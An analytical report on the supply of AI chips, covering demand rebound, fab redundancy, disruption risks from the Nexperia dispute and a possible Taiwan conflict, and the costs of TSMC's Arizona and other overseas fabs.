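Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, expects demand for AI to rise strongly as it gets cheaper. Friar, who is OpenAI's chief financial officer, cites the Jevons paradox to argue that lower prices make new uses worthwhile, such as reviewing every contract a company signs. Her examples are plausible, but she gives no figures, and OpenAI is raising money on the assumption that demand will keep growing.

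AI use has grown in recent years as prices fell, but it's unclear how much of the growth came from lower prices, because the models also improved and people would have used better models more even at the old price. Nvidia points out that models that reason in several steps produce far more tokens per question. That increases the demand for chips, but it is mainly a change in the product. Separating the two effects would require data on how customers respond when the price of the same model changes.

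Buyers' behaviour offers some better evidence. Google's engineers had expected the first TPU to suit offline jobs such as image processing, and were surprised by how many interactive services wanted it. OpenAI has a more efficient chip, Jalapeño, but says it will keep deploying Nvidia's accelerators widely for both training and inference. Richard Ho, its head of hardware, told Axios, "We're going to need a lot of compute." If OpenAI expected Jalapeño to reduce its total computing needs, the obvious step would be to buy fewer Nvidia chips.

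The rebound is almost certain while the shortage lasts, because suppliers have sold out of HBM and another buyer will take whatever one buyer no longer needs. It is uncertain after supply catches up, when developers could again buy as much as they wanted at the going price.

### A substitute for fabs, or a reason to build them?

For the next two or three years, better chip designs can add more computing than new fabs can. OpenAI took about 16 months to go from hiring a team to sending its Jalapeño chip for manufacture, while a leading-edge fab in the United States can take three years or more to build. TSMC can make the chip on existing 3 nm lines as soon as it has spare capacity.

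Over a longer period, the gains look too small to replace fabs. If demand for computing doubled every year, a fleet-wide improvement of 1.3 to 1.5 times would cover about five to seven months of growth. Designers of specialised chips will find further improvements, but GPUs will improve too. The gain from the K80 to the first TPU can't be repeated because GPUs now have their own matrix units and low-precision arithmetic.

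Specialisation strengthens the case for new fabs if the rebound is large, because each wafer then yields more computing that someone will pay for. The owner of a logic fab doesn't have to guess which design will win, since the same line can make GPUs, TPUs and Jalapeños. If use grows more slowly than efficiency, a fab that opens in 2030 could have too few orders to fill its lines. I think a large rebound is more likely, given how buyers are behaving, but the evidence is still limited. The case for new fabs is stronger for memory than for logic, because the new designs seem to save a good deal of electricity and some silicon but very little HBM.

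## Would factories in more countries make the supply safer?

Fabs in more countries would protect the supply of AI chips well against a disaster at a single site, but less well against a government that wants to interrupt it, because the chips would still depend on steps that only a few companies or countries can carry out. If the problem is a shortage caused by high demand, a fab in a new country would help no more than another fab next to an existing one.

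These dangers are easy to confuse because they all leave buyers waiting for chips. Demand can exceed capacity even when every plant is working normally, as it has for HBM in 2026. An earthquake, fire or power cut can stop a plant for months. A state can ban exports or blockade an island. The shortage of 2020 to 2023 came mainly from demand, and accidents made it worse. The dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia, which began in 2025, is a recent case of political interruption.

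### The shortage of 2020 to 2023

Early in the pandemic, carmakers expected sales to fall and cancelled chip orders. Meanwhile, people working from home bought more computers, and chipmakers committed their capacity to electronics companies. When demand for cars recovered, the fabs had no spare capacity. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022), they ran at more than 90 percent of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, which is very high for plants that need regular maintenance.

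Accidents then removed some of that capacity. In February 2021 a winter storm cut the power to three plants in Austin, Texas, owned by Samsung, Infineon and NXP, and delayed their supply by several months. In March a fire damaged a Renesas plant in Japan. Renesas supplies about 30 percent of the microcontrollers (small control processors) used in cars, and it expected to need at least 100 days to return to normal production.

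The chips that ran short were mostly old types. The department found the worst gaps in microcontrollers made on processes of 40 to 250 nm, in analog chips (such as those that manage power) at 40 to 800 nm, and in chips for sensors and switches at 65 to 180 nm. AI accelerators use 3 nm and 4 nm processes.

Carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected, and some analysts put the lost revenue at more than $210 billion, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Secretary Raimondo Announces Results of Request for Information on Semiconductor Supply Chain*. The revenue figure overstates the harm to the companies, which didn't have to pay to build those cars and could charge more for the ones they did build. Toyota and General Motors made record profits that year. Car buyers bore much of the cost, and Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, blamed car prices for a third of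 the year's inflation.

The department also asked companies about their chip inventories, and more than 150 replied. The median inventory of the chips that buyers found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 days in 2021. A foreign plant that closed for two or three weeks could therefore stop an American factory. Replying was voluntary and the figure covers only the scarcest products, so it doesn't describe chip inventories in general.

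When the department concluded that America needed to make more chips, the administration was asking Congress for $52 billion to subsidise their production. The department's data showed that existing fabs were full, which supports building more of them but is little evidence about where to build. Another microcontroller fab in Japan would have eased the shortage about as much as one in Ohio.

### How far the lessons apply to AI chips

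Carmakers ran short of chips partly because they had cancelled orders and lost their priority with manufacturers. AI companies are in a much better position because they can outbid most other buyers of leading-edge wafers.

If chip deliveries were interrupted, data centres would keep running on the accelerators they already have, whereas a car factory stops when one part is missing. People using AI services would probably not notice a three-week interruption. If it lasted a year, the world's stock of compute would stop growing and slowly shrink as chips failed. That would hurt companies whose use of compute is rising quickly, but they would have time to respond.

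The lack of one cheap part can delay an expensive product, and this lesson from the 2021 chip shortage does apply to AI hardware. An accelerator is useless without its memory and packaging, and its server also needs power-management chips, which ran short in 2021.

Akimitsu puts this in terms of cost shares. If an input makes up a share $\theta$ of a product's cost, a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about $\theta$ times that percentage. Suppose an accelerator costs $10,000 to make and contains $1 worth of some metal. If the metal's price rises a hundredfold, the accelerator costs $99 more, or about 1 percent. But if the metal is unavailable, nobody can make the accelerator. For inputs like this, a loss of supply is a much greater danger than a price rise.

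His main example is gallium. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium. It began requiring export licences for the metal in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. The price outside China then rose sharply, but gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that the increase barely makes chips more expensive.

The argument works for minerals but not for every concentrated input. Memory makes up most of an AI chip's component cost, so buyers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have to worry about its price as well as its supply.

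High prices also attract new suppliers, so a shortage may not last. Producers recover gallium from alumina, and Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but extract almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing ore streams could yield five times current gallium production. Adding the extraction equipment takes time, so a cut-off is most dangerous when it outlasts buyers' stocks but ends before new suppliers can start up.

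### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, based in the Netherlands, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2018. Nexperia made wafers in Hamburg and sent most of them to Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging.

The United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024. American officials later warned the Dutch that more restrictions were likely unless Nexperia removed its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, according to Jacobs in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff*. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch minister of economic affairs invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says he feared improper transfers of money and technology abroad, which could leave Europe without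 Nexperia's chips in an emergency. An Amsterdam court separately suspended Zhang.

The Dutch government intervened at Nexperia to prevent an interruption in the supply of chips, but the intervention led to one when China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese sites. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda had to stop making some cars, and Nissan cut production at two factories.

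China lifted the ban after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in late October, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. But the court's suspension of Zhang still stood and the company was splitting in two, so Jacobs was premature in reporting at the time that it was returning to normal under Chinese management. The Chinese unit complained that headquarters had stopped sending it wafers, while headquarters accused the unit of refusing to pay for them. By September 2026 the unit was lining up Chinese wafer suppliers, and a court in Dongguan had frozen Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*.

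Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others for allegedly building a rival supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). In November 2026 the Amsterdam court imposed new restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to 300 million euros. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Wingtech may be right in practice, since a Dutch court has no direct way to enforce orders in Dongguan.

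Nexperia already had plants in Germany, England, China, Malaysia and the Philippines. That spread didn't protect its customers, because most of its chips had to pass through both Hamburg and Dongguan. Suppose each of two sites has an independent 5 percent chance of stopping in a given year. If every chip has to pass through both, the chance that production stops is $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75 percent. If either site can do all the work alone, production stops only when both fail, a chance of $0.05^2$, or 0.25 percent.

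New fabs for AI chips can, like Nexperia's, depend on packaging plants elsewhere. Until TSMC opens its planned packaging plant in Arizona, an accelerator made in the state that needs TSMC's own packaging technique must be sent out of state to be finished.

### What a disruption in Taiwan could cost

The best-known estimates come from a February 2026 Bloomberg Economics study, published by Insurance Journal (2026), that models five scenarios ranging from war to rapprochement. In the worst one, the United States and China fight over Taiwan and the world economy loses about $10.6 trillion in the first year. Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* adds that Taiwan would lose 40 percent of its output, China 11 percent and the United States 6.6 percent.

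MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024) reports that Bloomberg's earlier version also covered a blockade. The conservative American news site The Western Journal includes separate blockade figures, published by the research firm Rhodium Group, in its article *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*.

| Event | Estimate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
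| War | $10.6 trillion (9.6% of world GDP) | Lost output in the first year | Insurance Journal |
| War, 2024 version | $10 trillion (10%) | Lost output | MUFG |
| Blockade, 2024 version | $5 trillion (5%) | Lost output | MUFG |
| Blockade | More than $2 trillion | Economic activity directly exposed | The Western Journal |
| Blockade | Up to $1.6 trillion | Yearly revenue lost by industries that need chips | The Western Journal |

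The two sets of blockade figures measure different things. Rhodium's leave out sanctions, military escalation and wider knock-on effects. Bloomberg's 2024 model includes trade sanctions, shipping and financial markets as well as chips, according to Taiwan News. Revenue is also larger than output as economists count it, because a carmaker's sales include the value of parts it bought from other companies.

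Building fabs elsewhere would avoid only part of these estimated losses. Fabs in Texas or Germany would replace some of the lost chips, but they wouldn't reopen the shipping lanes or calm the financial markets. More than $2.4 trillion of goods passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2024, and most of that trade would be at risk wherever the fabs were.

Suppose, using invented figures, that war has a 1 percent chance each year, lost chips cause a quarter of the damage, and new fabs elsewhere would prevent half of that quarter. The expected loss from war is then 1 percent of $10.6 trillion, or $106 billion a year. The new fabs would save an eighth of it, about $13 billion a year. That could still justify a large investment, but it is far less than you would expect from the headline figure.

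An event smaller than a war could also stop Taiwan's fabs. Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, warned in July 2026 that a disruption of Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economics ministry dismissed the concern and said the island's chip supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The ministry has an interest in reassuring customers, and TSMC's managers share some of the concern about the island's electricity.

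### Does dependence on Taiwan deter an attack?

Some people argue that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island, and call this its "silicon shield". On this view, China would damage its own economy by attacking, and other countries have a strong reason to help defend Taiwan because they need its chips. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, a reprint of a Bloomberg article, argues more broadly that a war would cost so much that even those unhappiest with the status quo have reason not to risk one. If dependence on Taiwan's chips does help prevent a war, moving fabs abroad could make one more likely.

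In the example above, new fabs cut the loss from a war by an eighth. If building them also raised the yearly chance of war from 1 percent to more than about 1.14 percent, the expected loss would be higher than before. This objection is serious because such a small increase would outweigh the benefit, and nobody can estimate the chance of war that precisely.

But the loss of chips is only one of the reasons a war would be so damaging to China. Even if half of Taiwan's fabs were in Arizona, China would still face sanctions, disrupted shipping and the risk of fighting the United States. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so China has less to lose from an interruption in that part of the market. Moving some fabs would therefore probably weaken deterrence only slightly.

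China's leaders may also give more weight to their military prospects than to the economic cost. Steve Tsang, a China scholar at SOAS in London, told reporters that Xi will not attack unless he expects to make Taiwan surrender without a fight or to win even if the United States intervenes. Chips could still matter, because dependence on them could affect whether the United States intervenes.

There is little evidence for a link between American dependence on Taiwan's chips and American willingness to defend the island. *What a Taiwan war would mean*, a commentary from Strategic Analysis Australia, notes that the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, did not mention Taiwan in a 2026 speech, although he had promised a year earlier to "fight and win" if deterrence failed. American companies depended on Taiwan's fabs about as heavily as ever in 2026. One speech is weak evidence of what a government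 would do in a crisis, but this one gives no sign that dependence guarantees a defence.

The silicon shield also can't prevent an earthquake or a power failure. A country that keeps production in Taiwan for deterrence accepts a larger loss from accidents, and from war if deterrence fails.

### What a second site can and can't do

A simple model shows how much protection extra sites give. Suppose that each site has a 5 percent chance of a serious outage each year from its own local causes, and that a shared cause has a 2 percent chance of stopping every site at once. These figures are invented. With $n$ sites that can all make the same chips, the chances are

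$$P(\text{all sites stop}) = 0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05^n$$

$$P(\text{at least one site stops}) = 1 - 0.98 \times 0.95^n$$

| Sites | Chance of total loss | Chance of some loss | Average share of output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 11.6% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 24.2% | 6.9% |

The second site provides nearly all of the benefit of adding sites, cutting the chance of total loss by about two thirds. Adding more sites can't bring that chance below 2 percent, so a company or government that wants to go lower has to reduce the risk from the shared cause. With two sites, halving the shared risk to 1 percent would cut the chance of total loss from 2.2 to 1.2 percent.

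Adding sites makes some loss of output more common, because there are more places where something can go wrong. If the sites split a fixed amount of output equally, as the last column assumes, the average loss stays the same, and the extra sites only replace rare complete stoppages with more frequent partial ones.

For AI chips, frequent partial disruptions are usually better than rare total ones. If half the supply continues, the most urgent buyers can still get chips by paying more, and they would pay a great deal to avoid getting none. Carmakers with five days of stock may prefer rarer disruptions, even if those are more severe.

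The model also assumes that local outages are independent, but whether they are depends on where the sites are. The 2021 storm stopped three plants in Austin owned by three different companies. A war over Taiwan would probably disrupt the memory plants in South Korea too, since Bloomberg expects such a war to shrink the South Korean economy by 23 percent. A third or fourth site adds more protection if it is far from the others and depends on different power lines and ports.

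### Causes that could stop many sites at once

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most immediate risk that all the factories share. A long stoppage at the largest of the three HBM makers would reduce the output of accelerators from every logic fab in the world. Advanced packaging poses a similar risk, although buyers have a few alternatives to TSMC.

A shutdown at ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, would disrupt chip supply more slowly. Fabs that already have their machines could keep running for a while, but they would eventually need spare parts and service, and new fabs could not open. A fire at ASML's Berlin plant in January 2022 affected the production of parts for EUV machines.

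A shortage of materials can also affect factories in many countries at once, because a new fab in Texas buys from much the same suppliers as an old one in Taiwan. Ukraine made about half of the world's neon, a gas that chipmakers need for lasers, when Russia invaded in 2022. The price of neon rose sixfold between December 2021 and March 2022. Gallium from China and light-sensitive coatings from Japan carry the same kind of risk.

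One company may also run several of the sites. TSMC's plants in Taiwan and Arizona have different weather and power grids, but they share engineers and software. A cyberattack, a flawed process or a government order to TSMC could affect both. If war shut down TSMC's research centre in Taiwan, the Arizona fabs could probably keep making their current chips but would struggle to introduce new ones.

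Terafab would remove some of these shared causes and create others. It would have a different operator, and it would make logic and memory chips and package them on one site, so no foreign government could hold up the chips between those steps. But one storm or power failure could stop all three steps at once. Terafab would also still need ASML's machines and Intel's process.

### Stockpiles, second suppliers and spare capacity

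New fabs take years to build, and other measures can cover some of the same dangers sooner.

| Measure | Demand surge | Disaster at one site | Cut-off by a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs in new countries | Helps, wherever they are | Helps, if they can make the same chips | Helps, if packaging and materials are safe too |
| Stockpiles | Help briefly | Help until they run out | Help until they run out |
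| Second supplier | Helps little if both are full | Helps, if the design is ready | Helps, if another state controls it |
| Spare capacity | Helps at once | Helps, if it is at another site | Helps, if it is in another country |

Stockpiles suit cheap inputs best. World gallium production is about 909 tonnes a year, so storing a year's supply for chipmakers would take little space, and gallium is a tiny part of a chip's cost. Akimitsu recommends stockpiles chiefly for materials whose supply nobody can rebuild quickly, such as tungsten and processed rare earths. The 2021 survey suggests that even a modest stock helps, since forty days of chips, unlike five, would have kept a factory running through the two- or three-week closure that worried the Commerce Department.

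Finished accelerators are poorly suited to stockpiling because they are expensive, soon outdated, and do no computing in storage. Buying extra HBM to store while suppliers are sold out would also worsen the shortage. Chipmakers and cloud companies would have to build such stocks in slack years, when the danger seems remote and their shareholders are least willing to pay for them.

Chip designers commit to a manufacturer's process well before production, so a second supplier has to be ready before an interruption. Preparing a version for each manufacturer means paying for much of the engineering twice. After the Nexperia dispute, the company's Chinese unit turned to domestic wafer suppliers, and its headquarters agreed with Tata Electronics to make and package chips in India. Getting that far with replacements took about a year for simple chips, and would probably take longer for an AI accelerator.

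A second supplier also has to survive until someone needs it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese material arrived. Akimitsu proposes that governments guarantee a minimum price or promise to buy the output, so that a dominant rival can't drive a new supplier out of business by selling below cost. A fab could face the same problem if customers value it as insurance but don't fill it with orders.

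Spare capacity is the fastest way to make up for lost supply, but the industry has little of it at the critical production steps. It is expensive because it spreads a fab's fixed costs over fewer wafers, so running at 80 percent of capacity instead of 95 percent raises the fixed cost of each wafer by about 19 percent. Chip buyers rarely pay that premium unless they remember the last shortage well.

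More sites make spare capacity cheaper, because less of it is needed to cover the loss of any one site. Two equal sites need total capacity of twice the normal demand, because each must be able to supply everyone alone. Three equal sites need 1.5 times the demand, and five need 1.25 times. This is the best safety argument for several fabs in different regions, but it holds only if the owners leave some capacity idle and keep the sites' technology at the same level. TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4 nm chips, so it could not take over Taiwan's 3 nm work. In the current shortage, an owner that left a leading-edge line idle would be turning away paying customers.

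## What does it cost to build fabs in new places, and why do manufacturers hold back?

A leading-edge fab costs $20 billion or more, and it earns that money back only if it runs at nearly full capacity for years. Manufacturers hold back mainly because they must commit the money long before they know whether customers will order enough chips to keep the plant full. Building outside Taiwan adds to the cost, but TSMC can now easily afford the difference. Late starts and a lack of orders have hurt the new plants more than high running costs have.

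### What an idle line costs

Suppose a fab costs $20 billion, can make 240,000 wafers a year, and has an owner who writes off the cost in equal parts over five years. The owner then has to recover $4 billion a year, however many wafers the fab makes:

$$\text{capital cost per wafer} = \frac{\$20\ \text{billion} \div 5}{240{,}000 \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Utilisation is the share of the fab's capacity that is in use.

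| Utilisation | Wafers a year | Capital cost per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 240,000 | $16,700 |
| 80% | 192,000 | $20,800 |
| 60% | 144,000 | $27,800 |
| 40% | 96,000 | $41,700 |

Suppose also, using invented prices, that each wafer sells for $25,000 and takes $5,000 in materials, power and other costs that rise with output. Each sale leaves $20,000 towards the $4 billion, so the owner breaks even at 200,000 wafers, or 83 percent of capacity. At 60 percent, the fab still loses about $1.1 billion a year.

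Manufacturers write off a fab's capital cost over five years, but the machines may run for much longer. A new fab therefore competes with older ones that no longer have this cost to recover.

Large sites are also easier to keep busy. TSMC's biggest plants begin processing about 100,000 wafers a month and can reuse expensive machines for different processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC founder says unnamed customers want 10 new fabs*. The company is now converting some of its 5 nm equipment in Taiwan to make 3 nm chips, managers said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A lone fab in a new country has no neighbouring lines to share equipment with, which adds a cost that construction budgets don't include.

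### TSMC's answer to Altman

C. C. Wei said publicly only that Altman's plan was too aggressive. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's chip plans were 'too aggressive' for TSMC* reports that TSMC thought three dozen fabs were too many and feared it couldn't keep them at least 80 percent busy, which it considered the minimum. Its own projections did not show enough demand for more than 30 new fabs. TrendForce adds that TSMC's executives thought even a few extra fabs would be risky because each one needs so much capital.

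The 80 percent threshold is close to the break-even point in the example. If all 36 plants had been the size of the fab in that example, they could have made 8.6 million wafers a year, about two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate of the world's leading-edge supply in 2025. They would have needed orders for 6.9 million wafers a year to run at 80 percent of capacity. At 60 percent, the idle capacity alone would have left about $58 billion a year of capital cost uncovered, more than TSMC's gross profit of about $50 billion in 2024.

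Altman wanted outside investors to pay for construction, so they would have borne most of that loss. TSMC would still have had to find the engineers. It would also have suffered if the owners of half-empty fabs had cut prices to take orders away from its existing plants.

Altman may not have been the only one asking for new fabs. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, told a conference in Japan in early 2024 that people were asking for three, five or ten fabs for AI chips, which he could "hardly believe". He guessed that actual demand would fall between tens of thousands of wafers and tens of fabs.

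### Has demand proved Wei wrong?

By July 2026 Wei was describing the gap between demand and supply as "very big". Robert Sanders, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, told him that analysts assumed demand for chips at 3 nm and below was 30 to 50 percent above what TSMC could make, and asked whether the gap was larger, but Wei wouldn't give a number.

If the world's whole leading-edge supply in 2025 had been 50 percent too small, which is Sanders' upper figure, the missing 1.6 million to 1.75 million wafers would have kept eight or nine of the example fabs running at 80 percent of capacity. That estimate is generous, because the 50 percent applied only to the newest processes. Eight or nine fabs is many more than TSMC's managers were willing to add in 2024, but far fewer than 36.

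Growth could fill more of them. In January 2026 TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year for five years, and in July Wei expected even faster growth. If the number of wafers used for AI chips grows by 55 percent a year from about 400,000 in 2025, the increase after five years would fill about 17 of these fabs at 80 percent utilisation. At 65 percent a year, it would fill about 23. The true numbers of fabs are probably lower, because some of the revenue growth will come from higher prices. But this calculation leaves out memory, and some of Altman's 36 plants may have been for memory, since he also approached SK Hynix.

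Altman was right that the industry needed to start building sooner, since a fab begun in early 2024 would probably have opened in 2027, in the middle of a shortage. But 36 fabs were too many for the rest of this decade, as Wei argued, and a rush into logic fabs would have been limited by the shortage of HBM. TSMC's spending since then suggests that it had been too cautious. It raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July, though Wei attributed part of the increase to higher equipment prices.

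### Why past gluts still matter

Demand for chips can change quickly. In April 2023, *TSMC's Heroic Assumption* (Patel and Wong, 2023) described low utilisation and a cancelled fab at TSMC. In 2024, TrendForce reported that the company's 5 nm and 3 nm lines were full, and Wei expected supply to stay tight through 2025. Wei estimates that a new process takes five to seven years to go from development to volume production, so managers have to plan across several of these swings in demand.

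Memory makers have been through worse downturns. Germany's Qimonda became insolvent in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, both after the industry had built too much capacity. In 2023 SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won, and Micron lost $5.8 billion in its financial year. This history supports Altman's explanation of why memory makers stay cautious. His view that their caution is a market failure is harder to establish, because a company that has lost billions by overbuilding may be weighing the risk correctly.

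Manufacturers also profit while they hold back. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin, when TSMC's was 67.7 percent.

Musk argued in UDN's *馬斯克開金口 Terafab明年6月試產首顆測試晶片* that existing chipmakers have good reason to avoid risk because they have spent so much capital, while his companies would take large risks and improve their process quickly. This makes economic sense. Suppose a manufacturer with ten full fabs builds an eleventh, and the extra output lowers the price of all its wafers by 10 percent. Its revenue falls from 10 units to 9.9, even before it pays for the new fab. A newcomer that builds the same fab gains 0.9 units because it has no other fabs whose revenue would fall.

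But an established manufacturer that holds back too long may lose customers to a rival. Wei said TSMC always considers competition when it plans capacity, and in October he told investors he had no intention of leaving business to others, according to UDN. Terafab's owners are freer to take the risk but know much less about running a fab, so they are more likely to end up with an expensive plant and a poor yield.

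Manufacturers also have trouble working out how much demand is real. Wei said he believed every customer told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If three AI companies each honestly expect to win half the market and order chips accordingly, their orders add up to 150 percent of what the market needs.

TSMC tries to correct for this by talking to its customers' customers, mainly the big cloud companies. To avoid making chips that end up in storage, its staff also check where new data centres are, how far they have progressed and how many server racks they will hold. These checks are useful for the next year or two, but they can't show whether people will still want so much computing in 2031.

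### Who carries the risk?

A buyer who is sure of future demand can take over some of the manufacturer's risk. In a purchase guarantee, the buyer agrees to pay for a minimum amount of capacity, used or not. Suppose customers guarantee the capital cost of 80 percent of the capacity of the fab in the example, or $3.2 billion a year, and then need only 60 percent. They pay $800 million a year for capacity they don't use. The owner absorbs another $800 million for the capacity nobody reserved, instead of the full $1.6 billion it would absorb without the guarantee.

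A guarantee is useful only if the company behind it can pay. OpenAI took in about $3 billion in 2024, so it could barely have guaranteed one of these fabs on its own, let alone 36. Both the company and its commitments have grown enormously since then. MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation* warns that if the demand forecast behind OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of commitments is badly wrong, the damage will spread to its suppliers.

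A prepayment protects the manufacturer better. The buyer pays a deposit before construction and gets it back through discounts on later wafers. If demand collapses or the buyer goes bankrupt, the manufacturer normally keeps the cash. Some customers have reportedly gone further and offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

The buyer can also own the plant. Wei said in October that TSMC would have to run any fab it shared with Terafab but that ownership could vary, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Such a deal would let TSMC risk less capital and keep control of its process, but it wouldn't solve the shortage of experienced staff. Musk also still wants to run Terafab himself.

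Capacity guarantees shift risk from the manufacturer to the buyer without reducing it. They make sense when the buyer knows more about future demand than the manufacturer does. If buyers offer them mainly because they fear being left without chips, they can finance a glut.

### Arizona, the best-documented test

TSMC announced a $12 billion plant in Phoenix in May 2020 and started construction in April 2021, according to Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC’s Arizona Expansion*. It later raised the plan to $40 billion, then $65 billion for three fabs, then $165 billion. In July 2026 it added $100 billion, for a total of $265 billion. The plan now includes ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026).

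The announced sums are less firm than they sound. When two analysts asked when TSMC would spend the new money, Wei said the schedule depended on the market and customer demand. This lets the company announce a very large programme and still decide on each fab separately.

TSMC's first Arizona fab was supposed to open in 2024 with a 5 nm process and a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. In July 2023 TSMC postponed it to 2025 because it couldn't find enough workers experienced in installing chipmaking machines. It brought in technicians from Taiwan, and American unions objected. Tom's Hardware's *New TSMC chairman CC Wei brands OpenAI's Sam Altman 'too aggressive'* (2024) links the delays and labour disputes to the departure of Mark Liu, Wei's predecessor as chairman. Volume production began in late 2024, earlier than the revised date and on the improved 4 nm version of the process, about three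 and a half years after construction started.

TSMC also had trouble with permits and suppliers in Arizona. Wei said in a January 2025 talk in Taipei that permits took at least twice as long as in Taiwan and that some chemicals cost five times as much. TSMC found it cheaper to ship sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and truck it to Arizona. Lack of water wasn't among the reasons TSMC gave for the delay, although Phoenix is in a desert.

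The later fabs are doing better. TSMC has finished the second building, although production there is due to start in the third quarter of 2027 instead of 2026, the original date. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that machines should go into the third fab in September 2027 and that workers are preparing the site for a fourth. According to UDN, the third could contribute to output from 2028, earlier than planned. Contractors and staff who have built one fab evidently build the next one faster, at least on the same site.

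#### How much more do the chips cost?

TSMC doesn't publish the cost of a wafer from each plant, but it does estimate how much its overseas fabs reduce its gross margin. NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026) gives the latest estimate as close to 2 percentage points in 2026, rising to 3 or 4 in later years as more plants open. TSMC's 2026 revenue should be about $176 billion if the fourth quarter matches its forecast, so 2 points come to roughly $3.5 billion. That is a large sum, but well below the $23.7 billion of net profit TSMC made in the third quarter alone.

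The margin gap between TSMC's overseas plants and its Taiwanese ones is much wider than 2 points. If the overseas plants brought in a tenth of its revenue, which is a guess, their margin would have to be about 20 points lower than at home to pull the average down by 2. With the average near 66 percent, the margin would be 48 percent abroad and 68 percent in Taiwan. For each dollar of sales, production would cost 52 cents abroad and 32 cents in Taiwan, or about 60 percent more abroad. A larger overseas share of revenue would make the gap smaller.

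Part of the gap exists because the plants are new. Any new fab, wherever it is, has to recover its full capital cost while it is still filling its capacity and raising its yield. TSMC expected the start of 2 nm production in Taiwan to reduce its margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. Starting this one process therefore reduces the company's margin more this year than all its overseas fabs combined.

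Customers pay some of the difference. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost her company between 5 and 20 percent more than the same chips from Taiwan. The processor die makes up only 13 to 14 percent of an AI chip's component cost, so even a 20 percent premium on the die would raise the total by less than 3 percent, which would matter little to an AI company during a shortage.

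Quality at TSMC's Arizona plant seems to be good. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, who led TSMC's American business, said the plant's yield, the share of chips that work, was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. That was an early result, and TSMC has never published enough data for anyone to check it. But Nvidia and Apple have kept ordering from the plant, and the Arizona business made a profit in 2025, so a serious yield problem is unlikely.

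#### The trip back to Asia

AI processors made in Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. The first Blackwell wafer from Phoenix, which Nvidia and TSMC presented in October 2025, still needed this step before its processors could be used in accelerators. A finished wafer weighs a little over 100 grams and can carry processors for about 20 accelerators, so air freight adds almost nothing to the cost. The more serious problem is that a blockade of Taiwan would stop the American supply at the packaging step.

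That should change towards the end of the decade. The packaging firm Amkor is building a plant near Phoenix that it expects to open in early 2028, and TSMC plans two of its own. Intel's rival packaging technique could help sooner. Wei said in July that TSMC's tight packaging capacity was limiting its customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's alternative because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. A chip designed for CoWoS can't simply switch to Intel's technique, though, so Intel's capacity mostly helps future products.

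### Japan, Germany and Texas

The other projects differ from Arizona in what they make and how much governments paid. For plants that have not started, the table gives the most recent target date found.

| Plant | First target | Actual start or latest target | Process | Public grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, fab 1 | 2024 | Late 2024 | 4 nm (planned: 5 nm) | $6.6 billion for fabs 1 to 3 |
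| TSMC Arizona, fab 2 | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | 3 nm | Included above |
| TSMC Kumamoto, fab 1 | End of 2024 | December 2024 | 12 to 28 nm | Up to ¥476 billion |
| TSMC Kumamoto, fab 2 | End of 2027 | 2028 | 3 nm (planned: 6 nm) | Up to ¥732 billion |
| TSMC Dresden | End of 2027 | End of 2027 | 12 to 28 nm | €5 billion |
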